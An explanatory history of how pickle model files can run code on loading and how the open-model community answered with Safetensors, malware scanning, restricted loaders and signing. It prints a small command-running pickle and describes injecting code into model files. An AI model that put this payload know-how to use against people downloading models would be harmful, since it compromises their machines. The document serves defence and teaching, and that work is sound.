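# How the open-model community adopted security practices after pickle exploits

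## How loading a model file can run someone else's code

Open-weight models are AI models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. For years people usually shared them as pickle files, a format that comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file can run commands on the computer that loads it. From 2022 onwards, the people who build and host open models introduced four countermeasures: Safetensors, a file format that holds only data; malware scanning on the websites that host models; a restricted loader in PyTorch, the main software library for building models; and cryptographic signatures on model files.

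### Weights, files and the people who handle them

A neural network turns its input into an output by multiplying and adding with stored numbers, called weights, layer after layer. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives a small example with two layers. The first turns four numbers into two, and the second turns those two into one. The first layer needs eight weights to multiply by and two to add, and the second needs two to multiply by and one to add. The thirteen weights sit in four arrays, each with a name such as "l0.weight". PyTorch's developers call this table of names and arrays a state dict. A large language model has the same arrangement, with billions of weights.

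A model's weights sit in the computer's working memory while a program runs and are lost when it stops, so the developer saves them to a file. This is called serialization, and loading the file reverses it. A saved file lets training resume after a break and lets other people use the model without paying to train their own.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model passes from one person to another. A publisher trains the model with a library such as PyTorch, saves it, and uploads the files to a hub, a website that hosts models for download. The hub stores them in a repository, a folder that also keeps their history. A downloader, usually a stranger to the publisher, fetches the files, sometimes through a company's own mirror of the hub, and loads them with the same library. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PICKLEFUZZER*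 (Applegate and Kellas, 2026).

The library's maintainers chose the file format for both publishers and downloaders, a role that is easy to overlook. A publisher typically calls the library's save function and a downloader calls its load function, without either giving much thought to the format.

### A file made of instructions

A photograph or spreadsheet file describes something, and the program that opens it decides what to do with the description. A pickle file instead contains instructions for Python to carry out. Python's developers call it "a program for a virtual pickle machine" in their source code comments. This machine is software inside Python that carries out each instruction once, from first to last. It keeps objects in two places. The stack is a pile where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and the memo is a numbered store for objects that the file needs again.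 The machine cannot loop, branch or do arithmetic. When it reaches the instruction STOP, the object on top of the stack is the loaded object.

Loading simple data from a pickle file is harmless. *Never a dill moment*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, traces the loading of a short list that contains a number, a piece of text and a small lookup table. The instructions in the pickle only make an empty list, push the items, build the table and append everything to the list.

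The difficulty comes with objects for which pickle has no instruction of its own, such as an instance of a class (a type of object) that some programmer has defined. Pickle does not copy the code of the class into the file. It records the name of the class or function, together with the name of the module, or code library, that contains it, and the loading computer has to find the code among its own installed software. Two instructions do this work:

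- GLOBAL takes the name of a module and the name of something inside it, imports the module, and pushes the function or class onto the stack. A newer variant, STACK_GLOBAL, takes the two names from the stack.
- REDUCE takes a function and a bundle of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and pushes the result.

Whoever writes a class can choose which function REDUCE will call by defining a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. When someone saves an object of that class, pickle runs `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone else loads the file, Python calls the function with those arguments. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the proper use with a class for arrays of weights. Its `__reduce__` returns a function that reads weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read.

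But pickle cannot ensure that the function has anything to do with rebuilding the object. A malicious publisher can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns `os.system`, Python's function for running operating-system commands, along with the text of a command. The downloader doesn't need a copy of the class, because every ordinary installation of Python includes `os.system`. Python calls `__reduce__` on the publisher's machine when the file is saved, then runs `os.system` with the chosen command on the downloader's machine when the file is loaded.

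### A file that prints a message

The manual page for Python's *pickle* contains a harmless file of this kind, which the developers typed by hand. It is 35 bytes long. With `\n` standing for a line break, the whole of it is:

`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

Loading the file prints "hello world" on the screen. The letters c, S, t and R, the opening bracket and the full stop are instructions, and the rest is the data they use. Chromium, the browser project, keeps a copy of Python's source code that defines each instruction in one line. By those definitions, the file reads as follows.

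| Bytes in the file | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and pushes its function `system` | function |
| `(` | MARK | Pushes a marker | function, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'\n` | STRING | Pushes the text between the quotation marks | function, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a bundle of arguments and removes the marker | function, bundle |
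| `R` | REDUCE | Calls the function with the bundle, and the message appears | 0 |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top of the stack as the loaded object | empty |

The text "echo hello world" is a command that prints "hello world". The 0 is the operating system's code for success, so the object loaded from this file is the number zero. The command runs at the fifth instruction, before the downloader receives the object, so inspecting the object afterwards can't prevent the command from running.

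An attacker would replace `echo` with a different command. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a remote connection for the attacker.

An attacker can easily make a malicious file return a working model, which is less suspicious than returning a zero. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a help page for users of the hub, demonstrates the method on an ordinary pickle that holds one sentence of text. A few instructions added at the front import `exec`, a function that runs any Python code supplied as text, and call it on a line that prints a message. The original instructions then run unchanged. They put the sentence on the stack above the result of `exec`, and STOP returns the sentence. Whoever loads the file sees the message and then receives the data they expected. If the inserted code printed nothing, they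 would not notice it. A pickle can name functions but cannot contain them, and `exec` gets around this limit by letting the attacker include code as a string.

Trail of Bits point out that GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because importing a Python module runs the code in it. This is true at least where the attacker can find or plant a suitable module on the victim's computer.

Pickle rebuilds complicated objects by calling functions by name, so none of this depends on a bug. Up to version 2.2, Python had a partial check: REDUCE refused to call a function unless a programmer had marked it as safe. The developers removed the check in version 2.3. According to comments in Android's copy of the code, they did so because nobody had done the security analysis needed for a guarantee, and no use of pickle seemed to justify the effort. The manual page now includes a warning never to load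 a pickle from an untrusted source.

### Why pickle spread all the same

People use pickle mostly because it is convenient. It comes with Python, so it needs no extra software, and one line of code saves an object. It can also save nearly any Python object. JSON, the text format that Python's developers suggest for untrusted data, can by default store only some of Python's basic types and no custom classes. It also can't record that two parts of an object share the same data, which matters in machine learning because one array is often a view into another. A researcher who wants to stop a training run and resume it later can save its whole state with pickle without first working out what that state contains.

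PyTorch then made pickle the default format for its save function, `torch.save`, so people used it without choosing it. In a thread on the project's forum, *Is new serialization format documented?*, a participant writing as "we" gave their view of the tradeoff. The developers of Torch, PyTorch's predecessor in the language Lua, had written their own format from scratch. PyTorch relied on pickle instead, which made saving robust and kept to Python's standards, but gave the developers less control and produced files that Lua could not read. The participant did not mention security, and thought the format was not worth changing because a change would make life harder for Python users.

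Many people who load pickle files probably do not know it, because the file extensions do not identify the format. By convention, `torch.save` files end in .pt or .pth. On Hugging Face, the typical name was `pytorch_model.bin`, where "bin" means only that the file is not text. Others end in .ckpt, for "checkpoint", a snapshot of a model during or after training.

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default saved models as ZIP archives. One entry, `data.pkl`, is a pickle that records the names of the arrays and how they fit together. The weights themselves are normally stored as plain numbers in separate entries, so the part of a many-gigabyte file that can run code may be tiny. For a state dict, a table of names, shapes and positions could replace the pickle. PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the state dict rather than the whole model object. A publisher who follows that advice has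 little use for pickle's ability to call functions, but anyone who downloads the file still bears the risk.

### Four responses, four questions

The defences that followed address different parts of this problem, and the hello-world file is a convenient way to tell them apart.

A data-only format is meant to keep a file from running any code. Safetensors stores arrays of numbers and a description of them. It has no counterpart to GLOBAL or REDUCE, so nobody could write the hello-world file in it. Anything else the model needs has to come from elsewhere. The structure of the network, for instance, usually comes from the library's own code. Publishers have to save or convert their models in the new format, which they can do only once library maintainers have written the software to read and write it. Where a repository offers both a pickle and a Safetensors version, the downloader's software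 must also choose the Safetensors version, since the pickle is still as dangerous as before.

A scanner checks whether a particular file looks malicious. Python includes a tool that lists a pickle's instructions without running them, and a scanner can compare the imports in that listing with a denylist of names that no legitimate model should need, such as `os.system`. The hub runs the scan, and publishers need not change anything, including the file format. Downloaders have to notice and heed any warning, and remember that no warning means only that the scanner recognised nothing bad. Hugging Face tells its users that the check is not foolproof and that they remain responsible for judging whether a file is safe.

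A restricted loader limits which functions a file can call as it loads. The pickle documentation includes a small example that replaces the lookup behind GLOBAL with one that permits five names, including `range` and `set`, and rejects all others. Given the hello-world file, it raises an error at the first instruction, so the command text never reaches the stack. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode works the same way, with a longer allowlist that covers what a state dict needs. An allowlist can block harmless models that use a function nobody thought to permit, whereas a scanner's denylist can miss harmful functions that nobody thought to list. Library maintainers decide what is on the allowlist and whether the restriction applies by default. Downloaders have to run a version that includes the restriction and leave it on even when a harmless model fails to load.

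A signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If the author of the hello-world file signs it, the signature is valid and the file still prints its message. Hugging Face likewise says that signing an upload establishes where the file came from, not that it is safe. Signatures do protect against substitution, because someone who breaks into a publisher's account or a company's mirror can replace a file but cannot sign the replacement without the publisher's secret key. This protection extends to Safetensors files, in which an intruder could alter the weights without adding any code. It works only if the publisher signs the file and the downloader, or software acting for the downloader, checks the signature against a signer identified in advance.

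The four measures also differ in how many people have to change what they do. A few staff at a hub can start scanning every upload, and a library's maintainers can restrict loading for everyone who installs the next version. A new format depends on many thousands of publishers, although a library can switch most of them to it by changing what its save function writes. Signing a model doesn't benefit its publisher until somebody checks the signature, and there is no similar shortcut for getting downloaders to do that.

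## 2011 to 2021: warnings that changed little

Programmers knew how to attack a computer through a pickle file long before anyone built defences for AI models. In May 2000 the Python developer Fredrik Lundh answered a mailing-list question, *Is unpickling data a security risk?*, with "yes" and a few lines of working code. Two people published much fuller attacks in 2011. Over the next ten years the maintainers of Python, PyTorch and NumPy, a widely used library for arrays of numbers, responded mostly with warnings, and only NumPy's maintainers changed their software's default behaviour.

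### Two demonstrations in 2011

In March 2011 the programmer Nelson Elhage published *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* on the blog Made of Bugs. The post showed how to attack a server that accepted pickles over the network. The server loaded each visitor's pickled login token before checking whether it was genuine, so an attacker needed no password. Elhage wrote a class whose `__reduce__` method returned the function that starts another program, and sent a pickled object of that class as the token. When the server loaded it, the server started a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, which took its commands from a network connection Elhage had opened. Elhage did not claim the attack was new and thought a competent hacker could work it out in minutes, but few of the friends Elhage had asked knew how easy it was.

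Marco Slaviero of the security company SensePost wanted pickle attacks that would work reliably against real programs, at a time when nearly all the published examples ran a single command through `os.system`. Slaviero's paper for the Black Hat security conference, *Sour Pickles* (2011), includes a library of such attacks and a tool, Anapickle, that inserts them into an existing pickle. In one demonstration, Slaviero altered a web page that the Django web framework had stored as a pickle, replacing its text with instructions to read the server's list of user accounts. When the server loaded the pickle, it got back a normal page object with that list as its text.

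Slaviero also searched public code for vulnerable programs, using two code search engines and the 100 most downloaded Python applications on the hosting site SourceForge. The search covered only obvious flaws, such as a program that unpickled data straight from a web request, and bug reports that contained typical pickle error messages. Slaviero found "a number of vulnerable applications". One was Peach, a software testing tool that an attacker could take over before entering a password. Peach's author already knew about the flaw. Another was PyTables, a library for scientific datasets, which in some circumstances unpickled the title of a new table. A website that let users name tables could therefore let them run code, and Slaviero found no mention of this in the documentation. A year earlier, Slaviero's firm had found web caches, including some belonging to the US Public Broadcasting Service,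 that held pickles anyone could overwrite.

Slaviero gave no count, so the survey shows that the flaw existed in software people used, but not how common it was. None of the cases involved a trained model. Much of what the open-model community did a decade later matches the advice at the end of the paper. Slaviero recommended signing pickles and checking the signature before loading, or moving to a less vulnerable format. Slaviero did not trust restricted loaders, having escaped from one that permitted only four of Python's built-in functions.

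### The warning in Python's manual

Python's maintainers had argued over the same problem ten years earlier. In October 2001 the developer Tim Peters opened a report, *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, after a user named Paul Rubin complained that the manual was unclear about the danger. One passage credited pickle with keeping Trojan horses out of programs. Rubin thought the code was also at fault, since it was natural to want to load data from strangers. By default, Python's own module for web cookies unpickled whatever text a visitor's browser sent. Another developer, Jeremy Hylton, replied that safe loading of untrusted data had never been a design requirement for pickle. According to Rubin, Peters and Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, thought correcting the manual was enough.

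Two years later, van Rossum and Peters (2003) removed pickle's partial safety check in *PEP 307*, the design document for a new version of the format. They argued that the check gave "a false sense of security", partly because known bugs made it easy to get around. They thought users were better off knowing that a format was insecure than trusting a protection nobody had examined. When Geoffrey Talvola asked in *new features for 2.3?* whether a loader limited to chosen classes would be safe, van Rossum likewise would not call pickle safe until someone had audited it, which he had not done. The developer Andrew Kuchling, in *Replace security material with a warning against unpickling untrusted data*, then replaced several paragraphs of security advice in the manual with a warning that included the sentence "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source."

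For the next sixteen years people argued about how visible this warning should be. In 2008 Aaron Watters demanded "a large red label" for pickle, but Oleg Broytmann thought the existing text was sufficient, though less conspicuous, in *An official complaint regarding the marshal and pickle documentation*. In June 2010 a user called techtonik complained in *pickle security note should be more prominent* that the warning was near the bottom of the second page. Georg Brandl moved it that October. In August 2013 Donald Stufft pointed out in *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity* that beginners who followed Python's official tutorial would learn to send pickles over a network without ever seeing the warning. Python's maintainers rewrote that passage in December to introduce JSON and give pickle less emphasis.

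In August 2019, Daniel Pope reported in *Big red pickle security warning should stress the point even more* that new pickle vulnerabilities still appeared in public records a few times a year. Pope had also noticed services that looked open to attack at a current and a previous employer. Within two days, Python's maintainers adopted Pope's new wording for the warning, which stated that pickle "is not secure", explained that a malicious file could run any code, and suggested signing data or using JSON instead.

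The web company Lincoln Loop had already explained why a better warning box might not help much. Its undated post *Playing with Pickle Security* asks how many programmers reread a module's manual each time they use it. The post's author searched the code-hosting site GitHub for `pickle.loads`, the function that loads a pickle, and got 36,375 results. The author then took about ten minutes to find a vulnerable project that companies used and break into it. The post proposes putting the warning in the code, for instance by naming the function `load_trusted_string`, so that anyone calling it would see that the data must be trusted.

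### NumPy changes a default

NumPy stores ordinary arrays of numbers as plain data, but it uses pickle for arrays that contain arbitrary Python objects. A file that appears to hold only numbers may therefore run code when someone opens it with NumPy's `load` function. From version 1.10.0, programmers could prevent this by setting the `allow_pickle` option to False. The default was True, so, as the Linux distributor Red Hat (2019) observed, a program that loaded untrusted files remained vulnerable until someone changed its code.

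On 16 January 2019 the behaviour received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2019-6446. The entry is marked as disputed by third parties. In the discussion on NumPy's issue tracker, one participant objected that the function was "working as documented and designed", and another called the entry "largely bogus". People on both sides agreed that refusing pickles would have been the better default, but they worried that changing it would disrupt users such as scientists who only shared data within a laboratory. One proposed a release or two of warnings before the change. Another commented that software distributors have to be seen to act on a CVE number whether or not there is a bug. That was only partly true, since the Linux distributor Debian rated the matter minor and counted the optional setting as the fix.

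In April 2019, NumPy 1.16.3 changed the default for `allow_pickle` to False "in response to CVE-2019-6446", according to its release notes, which list the change as backwards incompatible. It affected only arrays of objects, so most users probably noticed nothing.

Some teaching material stopped working. A standard machine learning exercise is to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative, and some versions of it stored their data as object arrays. A script on a Florida State University website avoids the error by temporarily replacing NumPy's `load` with a version that always permits pickles while it loads the reviews. In the thread *ValueError: Object arrays cannot be loaded when allow_pickle=False* on the forum of fast.ai, an online course, a student reported adding `allow_pickle=True` to the failing lines. Such fixes restore the old risk for the files concerned, but each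 requires a deliberate line of code. Programs whose developers never thought about pickle gained protection as soon as they ran on the new version.

### Fickling and the report to PyTorch

In 2021 Trail of Bits turned to machine learning with a post introducing Fickling, a tool that examines pickle files without running them. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works out what each instruction would do and writes the result as a readable Python program. Fickling can also flag suspicious calls. If it finds none, it still prints a warning that the file may be unsafe.

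Fickling can also insert code into a pickle, and Trail of Bits used this to alter a model from PyTorch's official tutorial. Loading the altered model would send a list of the files in the current folder, and the files themselves, to a remote server. The company pointed out that inserted code could change the model's weights as they loaded, depending on the time of day or the victim's location. It was particularly worried about cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure ML, which ran models that customers supplied.

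Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, the project's index of shared models, on 25 January 2021. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding more warnings. They said they checked models submitted to PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness, but did not investigate the publishers or audit the code closely for security. Users were responsible for verifying a third-party model's provenance and trustworthiness, they said. As far as Trail of Bits could tell, the maintainers were not going to follow its main recommendation, to switch to a safer format.

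Trail of Bits called this insufficient. Attackers were increasingly uploading malicious software under names that resembled popular packages, so a user could easily download the wrong one. An attacker could also add code to a genuine model's file while its published source code still looked harmless. A user would find the added code only by inspecting the file with a tool like Fickling. The company thought the remedy was straightforward because PyTorch could already produce a state dict, which would fit into a format such as JSON, and needed only a similar way to save the model's structure.

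The description "relatively straightforward" proved optimistic. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) notes that some developers also need to save the state of an unfinished training run, which even Safetensors cannot store. Trail of Bits itself judged the risk "far from resolved" in *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024). *DITTO* (2026) still found pickle prevalent among popular new models on Hugging Face.

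The question also came up on PyTorch's public issue tracker in February 2021, as issue 52596. PyTorch's developers did not address it in code until 2022, when they added an optional restricted loader, off by default. In their description of the change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, they cited the issue and claimed to address it only "to some extent". On a help page, Hugging Face invited users to join a discussion at PyTorch, still open at the time, about loading only weights by default. Meanwhile, PyTorch's developers, like Python's, put warnings in their documentation. The manual for PyTorch 1.8.1 already described pickle as "known to be insecure", and in June 2021 Meghan Lele, in *Add pickle security warning to package docs*, added a similar notice to the page for another part of the library.

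### Why practice lagged behind

The maintainers had good reasons for caution. A loader that refused to rebuild arbitrary objects would have broken programs whose users trusted their files completely. An untested promise of safety might also have encouraged people to load files they would otherwise have avoided. Critics shared this concern. Slaviero advised trusting a pickle completely or discarding it, and Trail of Bits wrote that attackers could almost always get around a restricted loader. Models on PyTorch Hub also came with Python code from GitHub, which users ran anyway, so a safer file for the weights would not have protected them from a malicious publisher.

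These are good reasons not to call pickle safe, but weaker reasons to keep it as the usual format for weights, which are only numbers. NumPy's maintainers compromised by leaving pickle available to users who chose to enable it.

Part of the delay probably came from how people exchanged files. A researcher who gets a model from a colleague has little reason to suspect it, and NumPy's maintainers had such users in mind. That trust could be misplaced. Pope saw little attention paid at either employer to pickles that staff exchanged over shared drives, through which one user might gain access to another's account. By 2021 this explanation no longer fitted model sharing well, because PyTorch Hub offered models from publishers its maintainers had not investigated.

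No one could point to a victim of a malicious model either. The attacks of 2011 were aimed at servers, and Trail of Bits made its own malicious model rather than citing one from a real attack. It is hard to justify breaking working programs to prevent something that has apparently never happened. But NumPy's change did not depend on a real attack. Participants in the discussion already considered it sensible, and an entry in a public catalogue was enough to bring it forward, even though some of them thought the entry was mistaken.

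Maintainers' incentives seem to explain more. A maintainer can add a warning in an afternoon without breaking anyone's program. Changing a default brings complaints from users whose code stops working, while a malicious file harms whoever loads it. Without outside pressure, even maintainers who took the danger seriously had good reason to choose the warning.

Trail of Bits also blamed a lack of training, since many people who used models had no background in computer science, let alone security. The 2024 study of supply chain attacks likewise called for educating developers. But experienced programmers made the same mistake, including those who wrote Python's cookie module. People also judge risk by how much protection the software around them seems to provide. In a public survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared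 models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub that used security scanners.

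## 2022 to 2023: Safetensors and its first users

In August 2022, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text and runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. Hobbyists were soon training their own variants, blending them together and posting the results for anyone to download. Most of these models were shared as .ckpt files, which were pickles. Stable Diffusion users were therefore loading pickles from strangers who went by screen names, whereas researchers had often exchanged them with colleagues.

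Within months these users had a program that refused suspicious files, a scanner with a graphical interface, and a new file format, Hugging Face's Safetensors. An outside security firm examined the format in March 2023. By November Hugging Face had made it the default format for saving and loading models in transformers, its widely used Python library.

### Checks for people who do not program

Many hobbyists ran the model through a browser interface called *Stable Diffusion web UI*, which users often call AUTOMATIC1111 after its main developer's username. Before loading a checkpoint, the web UI compared the functions and classes in the pickle with an allowlist, much like the optional restricted loader that PyTorch's developers added in 2022. If the check failed, the user saw the message "The file may be malicious, so the program is not going to read ..." followed by instructions for turning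 the check off by starting the program with the option `--disable-safe-unpickle`. AM1917 copied the message onto a model's discussion page in *Error Message in Automatic WebUI*, and found it strange, having followed the same routine with other models.

The check was in use by early January 2023, when another user posted an error from it. Developers of web UI extensions could permit extra classes, or skip the check by calling a function named `unsafe_torch_load`. That name puts a warning in the code itself, as Lincoln Loop had proposed for pickle.

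By March 2023, CodeZombie had published *a drop-in replacement for Automatic1111's safe.py* that would not load pickles at all. When the web UI tried to load one, the replacement looked for a Safetensors file with the same name. CodeZombie called the original allowlist check "not safe at all" and objected to letting a model file run even a limited set of functions, but did not demonstrate an attack that bypassed the check.

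In November 2022 a developer called diStyApps released *Stable-Diffusion-Pickle-Scanner-GUI* for people who were uncomfortable with the command line. The software index Ecosyste.ms describes it as a graphical front end for picklescan, an existing tool that checks pickles for dangerous imports. It accepted the name of a Hugging Face repository, a web address or a folder of files. Hugging Face also ran its own scanner on uploads.

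Some publishers did not know that their files could run code. In *Report*, YoungMasterFromSect told one publisher that antivirus software had found a Trojan horse in a checkpoint. The publisher replied that a checkpoint is "basically just data" and never runs. The publisher was wrong about checkpoints in general, but this alarm may have been false. The software had flagged two files in the checkpoint's data folder, which in PyTorch's archives holds plain numbers. A chance sequence of bytes among the weights probably resembled a known virus.

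Other users saw the same alarm. In *Report*, yonosoy told the publisher aipicasso in January 2023 that Microsoft Defender had detected the same Trojan in its model. Yonosoy suspected a mistake, because this had happened with other models, but still asked for a Safetensors version. Aipicasso supplied one by 5 January. In a similar exchange in *Report*, halr9000 was sure that the alarm was false but found it "annoying and preventable with safetensors". False alarms gave publishers a reason to change format even when nobody thought their files were malicious.

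### Malicious files, but no known victim

*Pickle Files* (2022), a December report by the security company HiddenLayer, described three malicious pickles that people had uploaded to public repositories that year. Each used Python's `exec` function to run a script that would give an attacker remote access to a Windows computer. The scripts connected to internet addresses that other malware had used, so HiddenLayer doubted that the files came from legitimate research or security testing. The company could not be sure that anyone had used them in a real attack.

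HiddenLayer did not describe any of the three as a Stable Diffusion model. Two appeared in January and July 2022, before Stable Diffusion came out, and the third had the file name of a website icon. The hobbyist site TechTactician, in *Ckpt vs. Safetensors In Stable Diffusion (Differences & Safety)*, mentions "recorded instances" of malicious .ckpt models but no major incident. The article is weak evidence that such models circulated, and it does not identify a victim.

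Fear and the nuisance of false alarms seem to have been enough to make hobbyists act. In the previous decade, the lack of known attacks had made it easy for library maintainers to settle for warnings. Hobbyists, by contrast, were the ones at risk and could protect themselves without breaking anyone else's program. They could scan a file, convert it or ask the publisher for another version.

### The web UI adds Safetensors

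Volunteers wanted the web UI to support Safetensors before it officially did. Patton wrote one patch, *Label and load SD .safetensors model files*. Nicolas Patry, the Hugging Face engineer who created Safetensors and codes under the name Narsil, wrote the version that reached all users. AUTOMATIC1111 accepted Patry's patch in *Merge pull request #4930 from Narsil/allow_to_load_safetensors_file*, which added nine lines to the program and removed two. The web UI now listed .safetensors files beside .ckpt files and loaded them with the Safetensors library instead of PyTorch's load function, and old checkpoints still worked.

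On 29 November 2022, an anonymous hobbyist posted *A guide on safetensors and how to convert .ckpt models to .safetensors*, which explained how to convert files inside the web UI. Users chose a model, selected "safetensors" as the output format and pressed a button. The converted model produced the same images as the original. The hobbyist did not think people needed to convert all their old models, but urged them to convert a model before passing it on.

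Converting a file is itself risky, because the converter must first load the pickle. Someone who converts a malicious checkpoint at home therefore runs the attacker's code once, and only people who later use the converted file are safe. The guide's author recommended converting inside the web UI, which would check the file first, and scanning dubious files beforehand. The notes for *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, a converter from the developer of the graphical scanner, contain a similar warning.

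Users then pressed publishers for the new format. In *Safetensors version?*, xnzakg asked for a Safetensors file and linked to Patry's patch. In *safetensors*, artificialguybr offered a company a converted copy of its model. When a staff member asked what the file was for, artificialguybr replied that Safetensors was the default in most programs for running such models at home, but did not mention security. The staff member accepted the file.

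Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, also adopted the format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists it as a user, along with the image programs InvokeAI and ComfyUI. Support was uneven at first. In the forum thread *How can I generate images using a safetensors file?*, one participant found only a proposal to support the format in diffusers, Hugging Face's own library for image models. Another had downloaded a large .safetensors model from Civitai and needed a separate script to convert it for that library. The hobbyist's conversion guide, last edited on 12 March 2023, described Safetensors as the standard and reported that most Stable Diffusion models of all types came in the format.

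### Inside a Safetensors file

The specification in Hugging Face's *safetensors* is short. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the JSON header that follows. The header lists each array's name, data type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers.

The smallest safetensors file that can hold a single two-by-two array named "w", with four bytes per number, is 81 bytes long.

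| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `39 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 57 bytes long |
| 8 to 64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The name, number type, shape and position of the array |
| 65 to 68 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1 |
| 69 to 72 | `00 00 00 40` | 2 |
| 73 to 76 | `00 00 40 40` | 3 |
| 77 to 80 | `00 00 80 40` | 4 |

The table shows the length and the four numbers in hexadecimal, in which 39 stands for 57, with the least significant byte first. "F32" means a 32-bit floating-point number. The two offsets are measured from the end of the header, so the array takes up the first 16 bytes of data. A second array would start at offset 16.

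To load the file, a program reads the first eight bytes and then the 57-byte header. It rejects any header longer than 100 MB, because a huge one could exhaust the computer's memory. It then checks that each array's size matches its offsets. Here, two rows of two four-byte numbers take up 16 bytes, which matches. Each array must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end where the file does. If these checks pass, the program treats the 16 bytes as a 2-by-2 array.

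None of these steps looks up or calls a function, so the file has no way to run code. A publisher could name an array `os.system`, but the loader would treat the name as a label. The header may also include `__metadata__`, a section for notes such as a description of the model. Every entry there must be text, and a command in it would remain text unless another program ran it. An attacker would need a bug in the loader itself. Patry's team reduced that risk by writing the loader in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and by keeping it to about 400 lines.

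The same simplicity limits what people can store. The format leaves out code and the structure of the network. It also does not let two names refer to the same bytes, so a model that uses one array in two places needs extra handling when someone saves and reloads it. The loader accepts infinite and undefined values, so the format does not guarantee that the numbers are sensible.

Other data-only formats already existed, and the specification includes a comparison that its author calls "very personal and probably biased". NumPy's format could not store bfloat16, a compact number type that was becoming common in machine learning. Protobuf, a general-purpose format from Google, limited files to two gigabytes. HDF5, which TensorFlow users knew, came closest, but it also lacked bfloat16, and its software had 210,000 lines of code. Most of these objections are about whether a format suits large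 models rather than its safety.

### Why the files load faster

Safetensors files can also load much faster than pickles, which gave people with no interest in security a reason to switch. A program usually loads a file by copying its contents into memory it has set aside. Safetensors instead uses memory mapping, in which the operating system makes the file appear to be part of the program's memory and reads each piece from disk when the program first needs it. The numbers in the file are already in the form the processor uses, so the program can work with them without making another copy.

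The format's backers announced the 2023 audit in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, where they described loading as "around 100x faster on CPU", meaning on a computer's main processor. Hugging Face's published speed test, which BOINC AI's *Speed Comparison* reproduces, used the small language model GPT-2 on a 2 GHz Intel Xeon processor. Hugging Face acknowledged there that programmers could get the same effect in plain PyTorch. The test therefore compares safetensors with PyTorch's usual way of loading, and does not show that pickle files are inherently that slow.

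Users saw a much smaller difference when they loaded a whole model. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* gives times for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a server with an AMD processor:

| What Hugging Face timed | PyTorch file | Safetensors file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading 500 MB of weights | 172.8 milliseconds | 3.5 milliseconds | About 50 |
| Loading the complete model | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds | About 1.3 |

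Loading the weights fifty times faster saved only about two thirds of a second overall, because loading was a small part of the work. Hugging Face also explained that users would notice no gain the first time they used a model, because downloading it takes far longer than loading it. They would also notice none after a restart, because reading the file from disk is likely to be as slow in either format. The advantage is greatest when the operating system still has the file in memory from earlier use.

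Hugging Face called Safetensors "a huge timesave" for hobbyists who switch between checkpoints to compare their images. The conversion guide was more restrained and listed "a bit faster load times" as a benefit after the end of "fear of 'pickles'".

Some hobbyists who had adopted the format for safety found that the new files loaded more slowly. The guide's author advised them to turn on `SAFETENSORS_FAST_GPU`, a setting that sped up loading onto a graphics card. According to *safetensors*, an early description of the library on docs.rs, the setting made loading roughly twice as fast as with PyTorch, but the developers had left it off by default because it had not had "enough external scrutiny to be safe".

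Developers of large models gained more, because the header lets a program find and read one array, or part of one, without reading the rest. A model too big for one graphics card must be split among several, and each card needs only its own share of the weights. Hugging Face reported that BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, took ten minutes to load onto eight cards from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds with Safetensors. Developers could also change how they divided the model among the cards without storing a separate copy of the weights for each arrangement. Faster loading gave teams that restarted a model many times a day a good reason to switch formats, even if pickle's security risks didn't concern them.

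### The audit of March 2023

By early 2023 many people were relying on the young Safetensors library to protect them from malicious files. Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, commissioned Trail of Bits to examine it. Trail of Bits had urged PyTorch's maintainers to adopt a safer format two years earlier. Two consultants reviewed the code from 20 to 24 March 2023. The company checked the fixes on 26 April and delivered its final report, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), on 3 May.

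They reported ten problems, none of high severity.

| Problem | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data could follow the last array | Medium | The loader rejects such files |
| A false array size could pass the checks | Medium | The loader checks the arithmetic |
| Few tests used malicious files | Medium | More tests and checks |
| Requests for part of an array could exceed its shape | Low | A check on the shape |
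| Different programs could read one header differently | Low | Clearer documentation |
| The Python version did not fix which versions of other software it needed | Low | Version requirements |
| Saving could crash on malformed header data | Informational | Removal of the faulty step |
| Arrays could be empty | Informational | No lasting change, because PyTorch produces such arrays |
| Arrays could contain infinite or undefined values | Informational | A note in the documentation |
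| The conversion script loaded pickles without restriction | Undetermined | A warning and a request for confirmation |

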